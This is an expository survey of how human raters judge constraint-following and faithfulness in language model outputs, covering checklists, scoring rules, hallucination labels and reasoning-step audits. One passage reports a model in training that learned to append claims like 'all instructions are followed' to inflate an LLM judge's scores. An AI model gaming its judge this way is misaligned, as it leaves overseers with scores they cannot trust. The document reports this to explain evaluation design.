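# Human evaluation of constraint-following and faithfulness in language model outputs

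## What are raters asked to judge, and why ask people?

In human evaluation of a language model, people called raters read the model's output and record judgements about it, called labels. When someone gives a model both a task and source material, two judgements matter most. One is whether the output meets its constraints, which are the requirements in the instruction, such as a length, format or tone. The other is whether the output is faithful to the source, meaning that it adds nothing the source does not state or imply. Developers use labels to compare models, train them and test automated evaluators. The labels contain errors, and how researchers ask a question can change the answer.

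### Constraints, faithfulness, factuality and preference

An item adapted from Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, shows how these judgements come apart. The source is a short passage about Apollo 11. It gives the ages of Neil Armstrong (38) and Buzz Aldrin (39), their launch on July 16, 1969, and their landing on the Moon four days later. A user wants a summary that is one sentence long, has no more than 25 words, and uses language a ten-year-old would understand. The model writes:

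> Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969 while Michael Collins stayed in orbit above them.

That is one sentence of 20 plain words, so it obeys all three constraints. The date is also acceptable, because July 16 plus four days is July 20 and an output may contain what follows from its source. But Collins's name does not appear in the passage, so a rater who checks faithfulness has to fail the sentence.

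However, Collins did stay in orbit, so a rater checking factuality, meaning agreement with real-world facts, would pass it. Conversely, if the passage had misprinted the year as 1968, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false.

Unsupported content is usually called hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called it intrinsic when it misrepresents material in the source, as in writing that both astronauts were 39, and extrinsic when the source offers no way to verify it, as with Collins. Usage varies, though. Under the rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a verifiably correct addition is not a hallucination.

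Whether unsupported content is likely to be false depends on who wrote the text. Maynez and colleagues asked raters to examine one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The raters found hallucinated content in 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, but the researchers presumed this content was true and did not check it. In the machine-written summaries, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. So in 2020, lack of support was a fair sign that a claim in machine text was false, but probably a very poor one for claims in the journalists' summaries.

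When judging overall preference, a rater says which of two outputs is better, or how good one output is, without stating reasons. The Collins clause might even raise the summary's rating, since it makes the summary more informative. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that preference scores reflect many kinds of error fairly well but under-represent factuality. They also found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors raters perceived, so asking about errors directly does not remove every distortion.

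An output can be faithful to its source and still not answer the user's request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document fully supports that answer, but the answer gives no reasons. The benchmark therefore includes a separate judgement of whether an answer addresses the request, and disqualifies answers that don't.

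The two main judgements overlap when the instruction tells the model to use only its source, as every prompt in FACTS Grounding does. One prompt tells the model to work solely from the information provided and to put exactly three bullet points in each section. Adding a fact from outside the source would be unfaithful as well as breaking a constraint, whereas adding a fourth bullet would only break a constraint. If the Apollo user had added "use only the attached passage", the Collins clause would fail on both counts.

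Benchmark builders handle this overlap differently. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes faithfulness and factuality among its eight types of constraint, and 88 of its 653 constraints are faithfulness constraints. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had prompt writers avoid requests that overlap with other abilities such as factuality. A score for "instruction following" may therefore include faithfulness or leave it out, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark's name.

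Researchers also call a model's written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which a reader cannot judge from the text alone.

### The parts of a protocol

A protocol is the full specification of a human evaluation. It has seven parts, and the table gives one possible set of choices for the Apollo item.

| Part | Choice for the Apollo item |
|---|---|
| Item | The passage, the user's instruction and the model's sentence |
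| Instructions | Accept whatever follows from the passage; ignore what you know from elsewhere |
| Screen | Passage and output side by side, with the questions underneath |
| Unit of judgement | One constraint at a time, then one claim at a time |
| Answer format | Yes or no |
| Raters | Three trained people who work separately |
| Rule for combining answers | Majority vote on each question, then the share of questions passed |

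Under these choices, the raters answer three questions about constraints, and the output passes all three. For faithfulness, the researchers split the sentence into four claims: Armstrong landed on the Moon, Aldrin landed on the Moon, the landing took place in July 1969, and Collins stayed in orbit. If two raters mark the Collins claim as unsupported and the third, who knows the history, marks it as supported, the claim fails by majority vote and the output scores three out of four, or 75%.

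Small changes to the evaluation would give different results from the same three raters. The 75% comes from an averaging rule, which reports the share of units that pass. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an output passes only if every unit passes, so this one would fail. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three raters had marked at least one word in common. By that rule the Apollo summary would be faithful, because one rater missed the problem. If raters couldn't see the passage, they could judge factuality at most. If they scored only overall quality from 1 to 7, nobody reading the results could tell that Collins had come up.

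Published papers often leave such choices out. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) listed 20 things that a paper should report about its human evaluation, from the wording of the task to the handling of disagreements. They read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in full and used a language model to extend the analysis to more than 1,800. Only around half of the papers included the guidelines raters received. This count is lenient because they gave credit for any information, whether or not it was enough.

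### Programs, LLM judges and people

Human raters are slow and expensive, and some constraints can be checked without them. A program can count the sentences and words in the Apollo summary and get the same result every time. IFEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, contains 25 types of constraint, all of which a program can check. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025) added 58 more after finding that most models had overfitted to the small set in existing tests.

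No program of this kind can tell whether a ten-year-old would understand the sentence. Incoherent text can also pass such checks. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that it can pass IFEval as long as it avoids, for instance, commas and the letter "c". They work at Surge AI, which sells human-written test material, so the argument suits their business, but anyone can confirm the example.

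Much of what programs cannot check now goes to LLM judges, language models that rate outputs in place of a person. *VerIF* (2025) compared programs with LLM judges and found that code was more accurate on "hard" constraints such as keywords and length, while an LLM judge was more accurate on softer ones. The semantic half of Xu, Chen and colleagues' *ComplexIF* (2026) uses checklists of separate requirements, each of which receives its own answer. Programs decide 2,044 of the 10,003 checklist entries, and an LLM judge decides the other 7,959. When the researchers gave identical outputs to different judges, a model's score changed by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models stayed nearly the same.

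Researchers cannot tell from those scores alone which judge was right. They also need reference labels, the answers they treat as correct, which normally come from people. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, chose the judges for a new version of FACTS Grounding by testing candidates on 320 outputs that people had rated. The best candidate scored 65 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives the rarer unsupported outputs as much weight as the supported ones. In Lee and colleagues' test, people labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". The LLM judges matched between 77% and 86% of those labels and did worst on "partial". Even to find that an LLM judge outscores people, researchers need a set of labels to score both against.

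This use of human labels matters more as direct human evaluation becomes less common, because more depends on the labels that remain. Mei and colleagues found that about 66% of papers on long-form text at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics used human evaluation (192 of 289), compared with about 44% in 2025 (351 of 806). These counts are approximate because they rely on automatic filtering, but the drop is large.

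Some of those labels are wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labeled consistent with their sources, had a language model propose possible errors, and checked each proposal themselves. They confirmed inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about one in four. Usually only one person made the final decision, so the corrected labels are also open to dispute, but on 150 examples that two people checked, they agreed 88% of the time. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that between 6% and 21% of the labels in four similar datasets are wrong, and says common causes include fatigue, inattention, thin guidelines and the subjectivity of the task. So when an LLM judge disagrees with a reference label, the judge may be right.

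### A short history

Researchers began asking people systematic questions about generated text fairly recently. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, notes that none of the 25 papers at the field's 1990 conference contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, summarization papers were expected to report ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a human-written summary. Researchers who did ask people mostly used rating scales or rankings. Summarization researchers could also use the 2004 Pyramid method, in which experts marked the important information in a text. Most of this work addressed whether summaries had the right content and read well, and very little addressed whether they contained made-up information.

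In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had raters judge faithfulness and truth in separate tasks. For faithfulness, three raters read each of 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked any words in the summary that the article didn't support. They had strict instructions not to let the summary's quality influence them. For truth, raters judged whether the machine-written summaries that contained hallucinations were true, and could use Wikipedia and Google Search.

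*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) evaluated InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human preferences. The main measure was still which output raters preferred. But the raters, drawn from a team of about 40 contractors, also scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction and whether it contained a hallucination. Their answers showed two improvements that a preference score could not have shown separately. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, and on tasks where the output should contain nothing beyond the input, it hallucinated 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

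Later benchmarks replaced the single question about constraints with a checklist. For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues had experts write 1,645 conversations, each with up to 20 criteria that a reader could check one by one. An LLM judge checks each output against these criteria, and the output passes only if it meets all of them. Xu and colleagues also used a language model to write new checklists, modeled on the human-written ones.

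The task has also changed where people still read the outputs themselves. Reiter describes a move from rating scales to having knowledgeable raters mark specific errors. Scales work less well on fluent text with errors in meaning, and crowdworkers may now have a language model do the rating for them.

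## How do raters decide whether a constraint was followed?

Most recent protocols first turn the instruction into a checklist, which many papers call a rubric. Someone extracts the constraints, writes each one as a question that a reader can answer from the output, and passes the list to a reviewer. Raters then see the instruction, the output and the checklist, and answer each question separately. A rule combines their answers into a score. Much of that score depends on the checklist writer's decisions.

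### Writing the checklist

One checklist in AdvancedIF, the benchmark by He and colleagues, belongs to a conversation about hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. An expert turned the user's instructions into seven questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Are there five to eight hikes?
2. Does each hike have a section, with the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header?
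3. Do one to three short paragraphs follow each header?
4. Do the hikes run from shortest to longest by average time?
5. Does each section end with the time the hike takes?
6. Do the times follow the required format for hours and minutes?
7. Do different trails replace two that appeared in the previous turn?

The rater answered yes to six of these questions. They answered no to the second because the headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined.

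In AdvancedIF, the person who wrote each prompt also wrote its checklist, so the questions are less likely to miss what that person meant. Other people then reviewed the checklist over several rounds. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) could not use this method because it collected its instructions from a commercial chat service and 14 existing benchmarks. Where no checklist existed, a language model extracted the constraints, and people then corrected every list.

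Under their guidelines, the people correcting a list must look for five errors. An item may be too vague to check, such as "your response must be correct". The list may omit a constraint, include one that no longer applies, or include one that nobody stated. An item may also misstate the original constraint, for instance by turning a request for a numbered list into a request for an unnumbered one. Each item must also be atomic, meaning that it covers one constraint and makes sense on its own.

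Atomic questions are harder to write than they sound. The second Ozarks question covers three kinds of formatting, so if a rater answers "no" without explaining, no one can tell which was missing. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, discarded items that combined several independent conditions. They also told raters to pass any that remained only if every mandatory condition was met.

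Someone who writes a checklist after reading a long, well-formatted answer may also start to treat its length and formatting as requirements. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, therefore had experts write their checklists from the instruction alone. Two experts each drafted two to ten yes-or-no items. A senior reviewer merged the drafts, kept only items that had consensus, and removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The team then tested the checklists on further outputs to see whether they separated good outputs from bad ones.

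### Answering the questions

Wen and colleagues showed raters the whole conversation, the output and the checklist. For each item, the raters chose "Followed" or "Not Followed" and wrote a short justification. They had to choose "Not Followed" for any omission or error. They had to ignore requirements that were not on the checklist and read each listed one in the context of the full instruction. Two raters worked separately and initially agreed 92% of the time. Another person checked all their disagreements and about a third of the remaining items.

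A rater's written justification makes an answer much easier to review. If one rater counts 25 words in a summary and another counts 26, someone can recount. If both counted 26 but one thought a hyphenated word should count as one word, the question needs rewording.

Peng and colleagues had raters check much longer material, namely research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and records of AI coding sessions averaging about 49,400. One coding item was whether the assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions to the user, either by quoting or by paraphrasing them. The user had asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. An LLM judge passed the output because the assistant had protected the key. The correct answer was "no", since the item concerned the hidden instructions, not the key.

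Peng and colleagues gave raters rules for deciding whether an item passed. Raters needed affirmative evidence to pass an item, so it wasn't enough that the behavior looked reasonable or that no violation was immediately visible. An assistant's plan to run a test did not count as running it. Raters were to accept a clear paraphrase unless the item demanded exact wording, but treat numbers and formats strictly. They were to report ambiguous items rather than guess. This process is slow. The project took about 500 hours of skilled labor for 2,458 items, or roughly 12 minutes per item, including two independent sets of labels.

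The five recent protocols differ in who writes the checklist and in what a rater may answer:

| Study | Who wrote the checklist | Possible answers | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The expert who wrote the prompt | Yes or no, with a reason | Cover only what applies to the final turn |
| Wen and colleagues | A language model or an earlier benchmark, with human corrections | Followed or not followed, with a reason | Any omission or error fails the item |
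| Zhang and colleagues | Two experts and a senior reviewer | Yes or no | Write the list without seeing outputs |
| Lee and colleagues | The writers of two earlier benchmarks | Yes, partial or no | Use "partial" only with clear evidence that part is met |
| Peng and colleagues | People who built earlier benchmarks | Satisfied or not satisfied | Pass only on affirmative evidence |

### Combining the answers

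MCJudgeBench, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes an instruction to write two sentences without the letter "e", using correct grammar and real words. The model wrote:

> Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree.

The checklist has three questions. The first answer is yes because the output has exactly two sentences. The second is no because "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e". The third is yes because the grammar and vocabulary are fine. The output scores 2/3 under an averaging rule and 0 under an all-or-nothing rule.

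For a whole test set, a common averaging rule is the decomposed requirements following ratio, or DRFR. It comes from InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark by Qin and colleagues with 500 instructions and human-written checklists. Suppose there are $N$ instructions with one output each, and instruction $i$ has $m_i$ requirements. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the output meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then:

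$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{All-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only when every $r_{ij}$ for that output is 1.

DRFR pools all the requirements, so instructions with long checklists count for more. Suppose one output meets both of its two requirements and another meets five of its ten. DRFR is 7/12, or 58%. Averaging each output's own share (100% and 50%), as Wen and colleagues do, gives 75%. The all-or-nothing score is 50%. If a paper reports only "the percentage of constraints followed", the phrase could refer to either of the first two scores.

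The choice between averaging the criteria and requiring all of them matters most when checklists are long. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases. They derived each checklist from the instructor's solution and had an LLM judge apply it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met an average of 88.4% of the criteria per question but met all of them on only 49.6% of questions. The gap between the best and worst of three models was 6.8 percentage points under the averaging rule and 17.6 under the all-or-nothing rule.

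The lists average nearly 14 criteria per question. If the model's misses had been scattered at random, it would have met every criterion on a list of that length only about a fifth of the time. It did so half the time, so the two scores together suggest that the misses were concentrated in certain questions.

Which rule is better depends on what the output is for. A data file with one formatting error may be useless to the program that reads it, whereas a business analysis that covers 12 of 14 points may be very good. Patel et al. note that many instructors might accept such an answer. He et al. compared the two rules as training signals. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF, against 53.6 for one rewarded for the share of criteria it met. But AdvancedIF uses all-or-nothing scoring, so the comparison favored the first model.

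The all-or-nothing and averaging rules are also vulnerable to different mistakes in the checklist. The third question in the letter "e" example combines grammar with vocabulary. Splitting it would raise the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, even though the output is the same. The all-or-nothing score would stay at 0, because splitting a question doesn't change whether everything passes. However, a single invented or overly strict item can reduce an otherwise perfect output's score to 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, while averaging would deduct only a fraction.

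### When yes or no doesn't fit

Some constraints are implicit, meaning that the user expects them to be met without stating them. Zhang and colleagues give two examples that few readers would dispute. Explaining blockchain to grandparents requires avoiding jargon, and planning a walking tour for elderly people requires rest stops and accessible routes.

Other cases are more debatable. One user in RubricBench wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' checklist required the model to notice the gap, avoid calculating from guessed figures, and ask for the missing information. An output that assumed 3% and calculated an answer therefore lost to one that asked for the rate. This is a sensible standard for financial advice, but a user who wanted a rough idea might have preferred the calculation, as long as the assumption was clear. The experts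 made that choice for the user when they wrote the checklist, and raters have to follow it.

Vague constraints, such as a request for a warm or professional tone, are hard to judge, so benchmark builders often leave them out. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer removed subjective items, and Wen and colleagues discarded instructions whose constraints were ambiguous or unreasonable. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the items in their source material as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information", which nobody can check without a fixed date or source. These exclusions make the labels easier to reproduce, but they remove some of the requests that raters would find hardest, so a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can get the tone right.

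The alternative is to replace a vague constraint with a more concrete one. In the Apollo example, the user wanted language that a ten-year-old would understand. Raters could instead check whether the summary avoids technical terms, and they would probably agree more often. But this isn't quite what the user wanted, so a strict rater might fail the summary for containing "orbit", a word that many ten-year-olds know.

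Outputs can also satisfy part of a constraint. Lee and colleagues allow the label "partial" for this, though they acknowledge that borderline cases remain difficult. In their letter "e" example, the reference label is "no", but a rater could argue that the output partly complies because its first sentence contains no "e". Raters who think of the constraint as a ban will consider it broken after one violation, while those who think of it as a task will consider it half done. If "partial" earned half a point, using that label would raise the output's score from 67% to 83%.

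Peng and colleagues chose two labels, arguing that a graded scale needs extra design work and much more subjective calibration. With two labels, a 101-word answer and a 400-word answer fail a 100-word limit equally. This caused a problem for Wen and colleagues when they used the labels to decide which of two outputs was better. They told raters to discard pairs in which both outputs broke the same constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less severely. They also discarded pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality. After these checks, 71.2% of the pairs remained.

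Constraints can depend on one another too. One instruction in MCJudgeBench describes a violent video game and requires an age rating, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The model wrote only "R-rated". This output passes the checklist's two questions about the rating. The other three are about whether the explanation exists, is short enough and is unemotional. All three are labeled "no", so the one omission lowers the score to 2/5. If the protocol had skipped the questions about the length and tone of a missing explanation, the score would have been 2/3. Either convention is defensible, but raters need to know which one to use.

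### Priorities, conflicts and earlier turns

A simple checklist gives every item equal weight. In the Ozarks example, forgetting to underline the headers lowers the score as much as recommending the wrong number of hikes. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't solve this, since any single failure fails the whole response. CFBench, a 2025 constraint-following benchmark, factors the priority of requirements into its scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future checklists could separate hard constraints from soft ones or weight items explicitly. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, and users may not agree on them.

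Wen and colleagues compare outputs without weighting the constraints. They rank one output above another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. Suppose output A meets the first two of three constraints and output B meets only the third. A meets more constraints, but the method leaves the pair unranked because a user might care most about the third. This avoids a hidden judgement about which constraints matter most, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

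When instructions conflict, the checklist's writer has to decide which one takes priority. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation begins, requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user then asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks on why Algiers is a good place for a vacation. Wen and colleagues give system prompts priority, so the checklist contains only the developer's requirements. The output that followed the system prompt passes all three items, while the one that followed the user's request passes only one, for containing at least one sentence.

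A checklist based on the user's message would have reversed the result. Whoever writes the checklist resolves the conflict before raters see it, so raters only have to count sentences and look for quotation marks. Without a checklist, it is much less obvious which instruction takes priority. When Wen and colleagues asked 16 automated judges which output was better overall, on items from a dataset in which such conflicts are common, 14 tended to rank the outputs in the wrong order.

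In long conversations, raters must also decide which earlier constraints still apply. AdvancedIF's conversations average 7.7 turns when they test carried-over instructions and 11.2 when they test system prompts. The checklists cover only the last output, but the requirements may come from anywhere in the conversation. For example, a rater can't understand the seventh Ozarks question without reading the previous turn.

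Suppose a user asks for answers under 100 words and, three turns later, requests a detailed travel plan. The limit may still hold, or the new request may replace it. Under Wen and colleagues' guidelines, it is an error to leave out a constraint that still applies or to keep one that has expired. Whoever applies these rules therefore has to judge whether the user meant the earlier constraint to carry over.

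### How much depends on the writer

Writing a checklist involves so many decisions that two careful people can produce different ones for the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore had two experts write checklists separately before a third merged them. Patel and colleagues also allowed for such differences when they checked their automated grading. For a subset of questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own checklist and graded outputs with it before seeing any automated checklist or score. If they had all used the automated checklist, comparing their grades with the LLM judge's could have tested how well the judge applied the checklist, but not whether the checklist was any good.

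Zhang and colleagues measured how much the checklist alone can change people's answers. They gave two experienced raters 100 pairs of outputs and asked which output in each pair was better. The raters chose the dataset's preferred output 92% of the time with checklists written by experts, and 61% of the time with checklists written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. The 31-point difference is very large, but it comes from only two raters, and it may well be smaller for ordinary outputs because the benchmark's pairs were chosen to be difficult.

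One of their examples shows how a bad list does this. A user wanted Java code to translate every possible database query from one query language to another. The experts considered this unrealistic, so their checklist required the output to say so and to define a subset of queries it would handle. The model-written checklist was based on the request as stated, and it required particular programming tools that the user had never mentioned. An honest answer with a limited scope passed the experts' checklist but failed the model-written one, while a misleading answer that claimed to handle everything failed the experts' checklist and passed the model-written one.

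Zhang and colleagues also compared individual items and found that five methods for generating checklists recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' requirements. More than half of the items that each method produced matched nothing on the experts' lists. An item broader than the expert's version did not count as a match, so some unmatched items may have been reasonable. He and colleagues trained a model on thousands of expert-written checklists, which raised its agreement with human lists from 0.64 to 0.79 on F1, a measure that combines the share of human items recovered with the share of generated items that match. The two studies matched items differently, so their figures are not comparable.

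These results compare people with models and give less evidence of how much experts' checklists differ from each other. Merging two drafts removes some of that difference by keeping what both writers agree on, but the merged list may lose a real requirement that only one of them noticed.

### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist mainly helps by making disagreements specific. Two people who rate an Ozarks answer 5 and 6 out of 7 may not know why they differ. If they disagree about the second question on the checklist, they can look at the headers. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with human raters doesn't show how much a good checklist improves on having none, because every rater had a checklist. The evidence from LLM judges is clearer. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred output 56.4% of the time without a checklist and 85.3% of the time with an expert's.

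A list helps less when items are missing. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same model random selections from the experts' lists, it was right 75.4% of the time with two items and 85.3% with eight. Even a complete list of the instruction's requirements may not show which of two outputs is better. In one of their cases, both outputs met every item, and the LLM judge broke the tie with a health consideration that was not on the list.

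Other problems fall outside the list. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grading generally checks the stated criteria and does not look for false or unsupported material elsewhere in the answer. The Ozarks checklist has the same gap. It covers the format, order and position of the hiking times, but not whether they are correct. Wen and colleagues told raters to consider only the listed constraints, so a rater who noticed a serious error elsewhere would have nowhere to record it.

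He and colleagues saw a model exploit such a gap during training. It learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the LLM judge into giving its outputs higher scores. The original checklists had no item against this, presumably because someone listing the requirements for a hiking guide would not think to include one. The researchers added two questions to every checklist, one about whether the output contained strange additions such as long self-evaluations and one about whether it was cut off.

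That fix worked because they already knew what to look for. A catch-all question, such as whether anything else is wrong with the output, could catch unexpected errors, but Wen and colleagues advise removing such vague items. Researchers can instead collect a separate overall judgement alongside the checklist, as Ouyang and colleagues did. If an output got a low overall score but a perfect checklist, they would at least know to look again. Raters still need a separate question about unsupported claims, such as the Apollo summary's clause about Michael Collins.

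## How do raters decide whether a text is faithful to its source?

Raters can check constraints by working through a list, but they usually can't check faithfulness this way because any statement in the output might lack support. They need a definition they can apply to whatever the model wrote. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, uses a definition from an earlier dataset of story summaries. Under this definition, a statement is an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state it, heavily imply it or logically entail it (meaning that the statement must be true if the source is true). The definition calls these "factual errors", even though raters compare the statement only with the source.

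The Apollo passage shows that "heavily implied" leaves room for judgement. The passage gives Armstrong's age in July 1969 as 38, which entails that he was in his thirties. It heavily implies, but never states, that he and Aldrin flew in the same spacecraft. If a summary subtracted 38 from 1969 and added that Armstrong was born in 1931, some raters would accept this as heavily implied. Others would notice that a man of 38 could also have been born in the second half of 1930, as Armstrong was. The definition doesn't specify how strong an implication has to be, or how much outside knowledge a rater may use to draw it.

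### Three choices behind every definition

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. It finds many gaps in what the papers reported, and that their definitions differ in three ways: what raters check the text against, whether a statement must contradict that material to count as an error or only be impossible to verify from it, and how many types of error there are.

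Most of the evaluations checked outputs against the input the model had received. Seven papers used external knowledge instead. In another 11, it was unclear what raters had checked against, so we can't tell whether those raters should have failed the Collins clause. Some definitions were too loose to help. Under one, an output scored 0 if it contained "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 if it contained a single incorrect thing or was gibberish.

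The reference that a paper names may not be the document that the model read. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in four languages, defines a hallucination as any proposition that is missing from a reference output. For its dialogue summaries, the reference is a summary written by a person, so a detail from the dialogue counts as a hallucination if that person left it out. This matters little within the benchmark, because the researchers created its errors by editing the references, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who applied the definition to ordinary summaries.

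Schmidtová and colleagues found the papers generally vague about whether unverifiable statements count as errors, and gave no figures. If only contradictions count, the Collins clause passes, since the Apollo passage never mentions him. So would an invented fourth astronaut, or any other fabrication about a subject the source doesn't cover. Counting unverifiable statements as errors catches these fabrications, but it also penalizes correct background information.

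Papers differed most in how many error types they used. The survey counted 24 papers that treated hallucination as one phenomenon, 20 that used several categories, 12 that distinguished two outcomes, and 11 that were unclear. These counts add up to 67 rather than 64, so they are best read as approximate. One evaluation categorized errors by severity rather than kind, separating major from minor errors by asking whether a newspaper that printed the sentence would have to publish a correction.

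### From two labels to four

In the simplest scheme, the rater finds the relevant part of the source, decides whether it supports a given statement, and answers yes or no. Krishna and colleagues' raters did this for short pieces of each summary, often single clauses. The answers are easy to combine, but a "no" could mean a slightly wrong date or an invented event.

Raters who use Maynez and colleagues' 2020 distinction must also decide whether unsupported content misrepresents the source (intrinsic) or introduces something new (extrinsic). Many later researchers instead distinguish content that the source contradicts from content that can't be verified against it, and the same error can be classified differently under the two versions. For example, one source used in a 2026 benchmark says that Belgium and the Netherlands call a certain kind of college a "hogeschool", and that Finland has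 a similar institution called an "ammattikorkeakoulu". A model wrote that Finland and the Netherlands both use "hogeschool". This error is intrinsic in the 2020 sense because it misuses the source's own material. But the source doesn't rule out that Finns also use the Dutch word, so a literal-minded rater could call the claim unverifiable and therefore extrinsic.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave raters four labels for each sentence of an answer: "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" and "Supplementary". "Supplementary" is for remarks that don't address the question, such as a statement that the answer rests on the model's understanding of the article. Without this label, raters would have to look for evidence for sentences that make no claim about the subject. "Supported" and "Supplementary" count as faithful,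 and the other two as unfaithful. If several labels seem equally good, raters must prefer "Contradicted" to the rest and "Not Mentioned" to "Supported", so doubtful sentences tend to count as unfaithful.

### Checking what a sentence means first

A rater can't check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was 25. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a two-stage test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

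In one example, a user asks a model about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The model answers that he was 25. In the first stage, the rater decides whether this answer is understandable given the conversation. It is, because the conversation shows that it means George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. If the rater couldn't work out a meaning, the test would end without a judgement about whether the source supports the answer.

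In the second stage, the rater adds "According to" and the source's name before that full meaning and judges whether the result is correct. Here the source paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as February 25, 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so it is correct to say that, according to this paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out. More formally, let $s$ be the statement, $t$ the time at which someone makes it and $P$ the relevant parts of the source. Then $s$ is attributable to $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$", reading $s$ as of time $t$. Somebody has to choose that level, much as somebody has to decide what counts as "heavily implied".

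Words such as "today" and "ago" make a sentence's truth depend on when it is said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was true in 2021 but false in 2010. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a web page dated August 1, 2024 lists "today's" price for a bank's shares, and a model reports the same price for August 8. Their guidelines label this "Contradicted". "Not Mentioned" seems at least as good, since the page contains nothing about August 8, but either label means the sentence is unfaithful.

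### A label for harmless additions

*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries written by 10 language models, adds two labels for gray areas to the usual "consistent" and "hallucinated". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) defines a hallucination as "unwanted" if it contradicts the article or lacks support, "benign" if the article doesn't contain it but world knowledge supports it (this would include the Collins clause), and "questionable" if the rater can't clearly classify it.

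This separates additions that readers may care about very differently, since a correct remark about Collins is less worrying than an invented astronaut. However, to use the "benign" label, raters must judge whether a statement is true as well as whether the source supports it. A rater who has never heard of Collins has to look him up or guess. That may be one reason raters agreed poorly on both gray labels, a limitation the benchmark's creators acknowledge. The benchmark's summaries were also unusually hard cases, so agreement might be better on ordinary ones.

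### Labels for steps of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had raters judge each step of such reasoning against the passages the model had received. A step is faithful if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the passages or validly deduced from them.

The rater sees the passages, the question and the numbered steps. For each step, they choose "faithful" or "unfaithful". If they choose "unfaithful", they pick one of four error categories, which depend on the type of task, and explain the error in writing. They also rate their confidence on a five-point scale.

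| Task | Error category | What is wrong with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Reversed reasoning | It turns a logical or causal relationship around |
| Deduction | Wrong argument reading | It mistakes what the passage is arguing |
| Deduction | Rule violation | It ignores or breaks a condition in the passage |
| Deduction | Overreaching claim | Its conclusion is stronger than the premises allow |
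| Finding evidence | Groundedness violation | No passage supports it |
| Finding evidence | Contradiction | It opposes an explicit statement |
| Finding evidence | Confusion | It attaches information to the wrong person or thing |
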